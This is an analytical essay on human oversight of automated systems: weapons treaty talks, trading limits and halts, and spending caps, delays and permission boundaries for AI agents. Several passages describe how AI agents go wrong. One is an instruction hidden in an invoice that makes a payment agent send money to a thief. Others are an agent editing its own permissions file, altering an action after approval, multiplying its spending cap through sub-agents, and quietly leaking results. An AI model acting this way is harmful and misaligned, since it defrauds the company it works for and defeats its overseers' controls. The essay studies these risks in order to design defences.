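Governments have not agreed on a rule for these weapons, which they have discussed in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since late 2023 a group of government experts has had the task of drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block the result. Drafts before the group have called for human judgment and control appropriate to the context, which leaves open whether anyone has to consider each person whom a weapon attacks.

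The group's work leads up to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of that year, but they had not done so by early October. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states voted in December 2024 for further talks on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The Assembly could start negotiations outside Geneva, but a treaty would not bind military powers that refused to join it.

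### When waiting is deadly

Requiring a human decision beforehand can kill people. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and shocks it when it detects a rhythm that could kill within minutes. If a cardiologist had to approve every shock, patients would die waiting. The device sometimes misreads a harmless rhythm and delivers a painful, unnecessary shock, but that is a much smaller harm. A ship's crew under missile attack could also die if the ship's defenses had to wait for human approval.

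This is a decisive objection to requiring approval in such cases, but it does not show that later review and an off switch are enough. Doctors can read the device's records at the next appointment, and they can usually suspend its shocks by holding a magnet over it. People did the most important work before the device had to act. Even with both safeguards, the device would be unacceptable if nobody had tested it, if no doctor had adjusted it to the patient, or if she had never agreed to have it.

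Anyone who makes this objection should also have to show that the delay is deadly. If a planned strike can wait an hour while someone checks who is in the building, not checking is the main danger to life.

### Six cases

The table shows how these tests apply to six decisions, assuming the system is right most of the time and the organisation keeps proper records.

| Decision | What a later correction can't restore | What waiting for a person could cost | Are later review and an off switch enough? |
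|---|---|---|---|
| A bank blocks a card | A missed purchase or flight | A thief empties the account | Usually, if the customer can reach someone quickly |
| An office stops a benefit | A home, or months without food money | Some payments to people not entitled to them | No. Notice and a chance to object must come first |
| A platform removes a post before an election | The readers it would have had before the vote | A harmful falsehood spreads | Only if the review finishes well before voting ends |
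| A ship shoots down an incoming missile | The lives lost if the target is an airliner | The ship and its crew | No, but approval of every shot may be worse |
| A weapon strikes a person | A life | Often little in a planned strike, but possibly lives under fire | No |
| An AI agent sends money | Whatever a thief has moved on | A late payment | For small sums. Large or unusual payments need approval |

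The law divides these cases differently. Of the six, only the stopped benefit clearly falls under Article 14 of the AI Act, and only if the software counts as AI. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts financial fraud detection, and it excludes military systems. An agent that pays invoices is not high-risk merely because it handles money.

In the case of the post, whether later review is enough depends on a deadline. If a platform wrongly removes a candidate's statement on Thursday and voting ends on Sunday, a five-day review restores it on Tuesday, too late to help her. A review within three hours would save most of the post's value. Leaving every disputed post online until someone has checked it isn't safe either, because a post that gives the wrong date for the vote can do all its harm within a day. The platform could therefore move election posts to the front of the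 review queue in the final week.

Besides the size of a payment, the combination of things the AI agent can do is a warning sign. The Spanish data protection authority has adopted a rule of thumb that Nannini and colleagues call the "rule of 2". Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: process material from untrusted sources, access sensitive data, and take autonomous actions that affect people. An agent that reads invoices from strangers, has access to the company's bank details and can make payments does all three. Someone could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent send money to the wrong account.

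If a person approves only the large payments, the small ones still go through without approval, and they may add up. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe the same problem in an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she looks only at the overall pattern, she may discover too late that the agent has been declining requests from students she wanted to meet for weeks, or has disclosed unpublished results a little at a time. No single message would have looked serious enough to hold for her approval.

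## Controls set before the system runs

The research leader can set some limits before her agent answers its first message. She can forbid it to send unpublished results outside her group, and she can make it stop and ask her once it has declined two students in a week. Software then applies these limits to every message without her having to read each one.

Baum and Laux call this *anticipatory* oversight. A person sets limits in advance on which decisions the system may make, rather than approving or vetoing each one. Every design choice affects what a system does later, so Baum and Laux give three conditions that separate such limits from ordinary design. The limit must govern a system that is in service. It must fit the particular setting where the system is used, rather than the system's behaviour in general. Above all, people must be able to inspect what the system has done and revise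 the limit.

One example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to step in. A person who can adjust the braking sensitivity, perhaps within a legal range, exercises anticipatory oversight over the braking. If the manufacturer has permanently fixed the sensitivity, it is part of the design.

The last condition requires only that someone *can* revise the limit. A spending cap seems to meet it even if the finance director who could change the cap hasn't looked at it for four years. But she wouldn't be an overseer in Baum and Laux's stricter sense, because she isn't prepared to notice that the cap has become wrong.

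### Limits on size and rate

Nobody can approve each order that a trading program sends within a fraction of a millisecond, so financial regulators require limits set in advance. Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has required American brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The broker decides beforehand how much credit each customer may use and how much of its own capital it will risk. Its software must reject orders that would exceed these limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Knight Capital was subject to this rule in 2012, but the $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up did not block any orders.

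The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018, require a firm to set a price range, a maximum value and a maximum volume for orders, and a maximum number of messages to the exchange. If the firm still wants to send an order that these limits have blocked, its risk managers must check that trade and a designated person must authorise it. The firm must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat, and the program must shut down at that limit until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

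Once a program reaches this limit on repetition, it stays off until someone restarts it. The harm therefore ends even if staff are asleep or looking at the wrong screen, whereas a system with only an off switch keeps running until someone stops it.

To contain the total, a firm has to limit the value of all the orders a program can send in a given time, as well as the size of each order. If the firm only caps each order at $1 million, a faulty program can still send a thousand orders of $999,000.

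### Automatic pauses

A trading halt gives people time to see what is happening. Before 3:25 p.m., the American exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. Trades in most large companies' shares must also normally stay within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

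People choose these thresholds long before a crash, and computers apply them. During a halt, traders can read the news, telephone clients and cancel orders. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for that, but it interrupted a cascade of automatic selling.

A pause gives people time to think, but it doesn't determine what they conclude. On 16 March 2020, early in the pandemic, trading halted just after the market opened because the index had reached the 7% threshold, and the index still ended the day down 12%. Traders may have had good reasons to sell.

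A badly chosen threshold can speed up a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the index reached both thresholds, and trading ended less than half an hour after it began. The usual explanation is that after the first pause, traders rushed to sell before the market closed for the day. The regulator suspended the scheme after four trading days. Whoever sets a limit therefore has to consider how people will behave when they know the system is close to it.

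### Delays and staged releases

A deliberate delay lengthens *h*, the time between a wrong output and the harm, which gives people longer to step in. If a bank holds each outgoing payment for ten minutes, it can cancel a wrong payment during that time. After that, it has to ask the recipient, who may be a thief, to return the money.

A delay allows human control only if it is long enough for a person to act. The American stock exchange IEX slows incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through a long coil of cable. This makes trading fairer to slower firms, because the exchange can update its prices before the fastest traders exploit old ones, but the delay is too short for a person to intervene.

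Organisations can also apply a change to a few people first. The faulty update to the bank's fraud filter cost customers $2,000 a minute, or $120,000 in the hour before the bank shut the filter down. If the bank had first tried the update on 1% of payments, the same hour would have cost $1,200. But one wrong block a minute is much harder to notice than a hundred. If the bank took ten hours to find the fault, customers would lose $12,000, which is still a tenth of the original loss. The bank would probably find it sooner by comparing the 1% with the other payments.

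### A payment agent with a cap and a delay

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, which total about $40,000 a day, from an account that holds $2 million. A thief hides an instruction in an invoice, and the agent starts sending him money. Without payment limits, the agent could empty the account in seconds.

The finance director adds a cap of $10,000 in any 60 minutes and a ten-minute delay during which staff can cancel a payment. Let *C* be the cap, *D* the delay, and *T* the time from the first fraudulent order until someone stops the agent and cancels all waiting payments, with both times in minutes. In the worst case, the agent orders the full $10,000 at once, and does so again as soon as each hour is up. If *T* is less than *D*, the company loses nothing. Otherwise it loses at most

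*C* × (1 + ⌊(*T* − *D*)/60⌋),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

| Someone stops the agent after | No limits | Cap only | Cap and delay | Cap, delay and a $50,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $2 million | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 65 minutes | $2 million | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 62½ hours (a weekend) | $2 million | $630,000 | $630,000 | $50,000 |

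Even with both the cap and the delay, the company can lose $630,000 over a weekend, because the agent may spend $10,000 an hour and nobody is there to cancel anything. The last column adds a budget of $50,000 that only a person can renew. If the director renews it each working morning, it covers the usual invoices, and the company can't lose more than $50,000 however long everyone is away.

The delay could also be much longer. An invoice is often due in 30 days, so the company could hold every payment until the next working day and have a clerk read the list each morning. If she recognised all the fraudulent payments, the company would lose nothing. A ten-minute delay would make more sense for a service whose customers are waiting for their money.

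These maximums hold only if the agent can't change its own limits or pay by another route. They also cover only payments, so they don't stop an agent from e-mailing the company's bank details to the thief.

### Permission boundaries for AI agents

An agent may be able to change its own limits, depending on where the company puts them. If a limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model may misread it or follow a hidden instruction that contradicts it. Nannini and colleagues therefore want an agent's privileges to be restricted outside the language model. A payment service, for example, can reject a transfer regardless of the model's output.

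*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such boundaries on a platform where AI agents help scientists run computations. An agent may edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking. It needs approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because it could otherwise alter the file that holds its own permissions. It also has to ask before submitting a computation. The platform has a setting that lets agents act without any confirmation, but its developers have not yet applied it to any type of action.

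The rules for such boundaries usually sort actions into those the agent may never take, those it may always take, and those it must ask about first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking the prohibitions first, so that no permission can override them, and referring any action that neither list covers to a person. Categories that are too broad block harmless actions, but very narrow ones require someone to keep a long list up to date.

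*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to stop and ask a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the action costs more than the agent may spend on its own. A person sets the list and the spending limit. The estimated chance of success is a less reliable test, because an agent that has been fooled may be confident of success.

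Nobody can list every irreversible action beforehand. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents work together on the web and files, a language model judges whether an action needs approval. Its written criteria include whether the action would be hard to undo, and the default in uncertain cases is to request approval. This covers actions nobody anticipated, but the model can misjudge them, so it makes sense to keep fixed limits for the worst outcomes.

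Agents that can create other agents pose a further problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that a new agent should generally receive only a subset of its parent's permissions. This is not enough for spending limits. If an agent with a $10,000 cap creates 20 others and each gets its own $10,000 cap, none has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend $200,000, so they have to share a single cap.

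When an action is held for approval, the software also has to make sure that the agent doesn't change it in the meantime. Under the scheme in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves the complete details of a risky action and sends them to the approver, while the agent goes on with other tasks. If the approver agrees, the software carries out the action with exactly the details she saw, so the agent can't get approval for one payment and make another. If she refuses, the agent receives her reasons.

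*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". Asking only at the start is also weak, because the user can't yet see what the agent will do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that people must be able to withdraw an agent's authority in the middle of a task, and that a mechanism must then stop its next action. It also says the approver should see what the agent is about to do, what data it will use, and which sources influenced the request. With that information, a clerk could notice that the idea of paying a new account came from the invoice itself.

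### Limits on targets, area and time

The commander of an Aegis ship can combine four levels of autonomy. According to Davidovic, the choice depends on the ship's location and the expected threats. Near a busy air route, for instance, the commander might require a person to confirm every shot at an aircraft but let the system fire by itself at low, fast missiles.

A cautious setting doesn't guarantee a good decision. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order to fire after members of his crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing.

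Limits matter even more for weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) describes how the people who deploy such a weapon can restrict it. The simplest limits are physical. For example, a weapon with a range of five miles can't hit a city fifty miles away. Deployers can also set the weapon to deactivate after an hour, and choose when and where to launch it.

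Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can set limits to make up for what it can't recognise. They can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be at work. They can also require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, and give it a list of markings it must never fire on.

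Limiting a weapon to a narrow type of target still leaves people at risk. Harpy, an Israeli weapon that Davidovic also discusses, searches a preset area for enemy radars and destroys them. It doesn't aim at people, but some worry that it can't assess the harm to anyone near the radar. Someone has to check the area beforehand, and that check becomes less reliable the longer the weapon stays in the air.

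### Harm that nobody foresaw

Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete set of rules in advance, because a new fact can always turn a good reason into a bad one. In their example, a research leader lets her agent decline unsolicited requests from journalists, and then an old collaborator writes to her as a journalist. They recommend that she also tell the agent what it is for, which considerations matter to her, and when to hand a case back, such as when it is unlike earlier ones. She then repeatedly inspects what the agent has done and revises the rules.

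This makes advance limits depend on later review. The first student whom the agent wrongly turns away loses her meeting before anyone improves the rules. Correcting rules after a mistake is tolerable for an agent that schedules meetings, but not for one that controls missiles. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should not deploy a high-risk agent until technology lets them express their reasons to it, inspect its behaviour and revise its rules.

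Some limits require less foresight than others. The finance director's cap limits the loss from a wrong payment whether the cause is a thief, a software fault or a misread decimal point, so she only has to foresee the kind of harm. Where possible, an organisation should therefore limit quantities such as money, time and the number of people affected, rather than try to list everything that might go wrong. But a cap on money doesn't protect the students, because there is no obvious unit for measuring the harm to them.

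Systems that keep learning raise the same problem in another form, because their behaviour can drift away from what people tested. Ibo van de Poel (2023), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, proposes in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that an AI system could store versions of itself over time, so that people can undo the drift by returning to an earlier one. Designers would build this in as a fixed constraint that the system can't change through learning. People would also need to be able to find out how and why the system had changed, to know which version to restore.

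Van de Poel asks only that the system's development be reversible. He considers it unrealistic to demand that all the system's consequences be reversible. Suppose a bank's fraud filter has learned since March to block honest customers. Restoring the March version would prevent further blocks of that kind, but it wouldn't reimburse customers for late fees caused by earlier ones. The filter would also lose its ability to detect the frauds it has learned to recognise since March.

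Van de Poel also warns against designs that remove people's freedom to intervene. A lock that forces a chain saw's user to keep both hands on it is worth the loss of freedom. But people need to be able to change a system whose effects they can't predict, even though this also lets them misuse it. So the director should be able to change a spending cap with some effort, but the agent should not be able to change it at all.

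### Pressure to loosen the limits

People notice at once when a limit blocks something useful, but they don't see the disasters it prevents. Suppose the $10,000 cap holds up an important supplier, and the company raises it by 20%. If this happens every quarter, the cap reaches about $43,000 after two years. The most the company can lose in an hour has then more than quadrupled, although nobody decided to accept four times the risk. Many Claude Code users did something similar when they wrote their broad permission rules.

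Competition adds to the pressure to loosen limits. A trading firm with tight limits misses trades that its rivals make, and an army that confines its weapons to small areas may find fewer targets than its enemy does. A trading halt removes this disadvantage because it stops all firms at once. The market access rule removes only part of it. The rule binds every American broker but lets each set its own limits, so a broker can comply with very high ones.

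An organisation can make it harder to loosen a limit than to tighten it. Anyone could lower the cap at once, but raising it would require two people, a written reason and a new calculation of the greatest possible loss. Increases could also expire after a month, so a cap raised to pay a supplier would return to $10,000 unless someone justified the increase again.

### Is it human control?

Suppose a pilot orders an unmanned aircraft to attack any tank in a valley and then flies on. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. Article 36 likewise thought it obvious that setting some of a mission's parameters is not enough for human control. On this view, nobody controls the individual attack, even if the aircraft is reliable.

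Wood concludes that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can see or stop it after launch. The person who deploys it must know it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and must know how to restrict it. People then control the policy the weapon follows, though not each shot, and in Wood's terms the weapon extends their will.

Wood contrasts this with systems to which people *offload* their will, such as software that recommends targets. An officer who approves whatever the software suggests makes the final decision, but may have less control than one who planned every limit of an autonomous attack. This is a good argument against equating control with approval. However, the contrast is weaker if the second officer also gets her limits from software and accepts them without thinking.

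Wood's main argument against requiring control over each attack is that it would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons and would also rule out missile defences that armies already use. Supporters of a ban won't mind the first consequence, and they could exempt missile defences. Wood's comparison with ordinary weapons is stronger. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building can't choose where each fragment goes, and an artillery crew can't call back a shell. If they control their weapons, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon would be out of control just because it can't be recalled.

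Wood's idea of control is quite weak. He writes that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air has meaningful control over the rifle and merely uses it with criminal negligence. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that users be able to foresee the results. It also means that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while it endangers everyone nearby. Wood accepts that control doesn't make a weapon's use permissible, and he says his article is not necessarily an argument in favour of such weapons. He assumes that states act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

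Limits may exist only on paper. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control if nobody really reads the records or changes anything. They think their approach makes such cases easier to recognise, but it can't prevent them.

Wood's requirement that officers foresee what a weapon will attack is a better test of control than whether they have set limits on it. An officer who confines an anti-tank weapon to one field for ten minutes, after checking the field for tractors, can predict fairly precisely what it will attack, but she couldn't do so if she released it over a whole district for a week. An army could test this in exercises by having officers list what a weapon will attack and comparing their lists with what it actually attacks. If the lists are often wrong, the officers don't control the weapon in the sense Wood requires,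 even if it never leaves the area they set.
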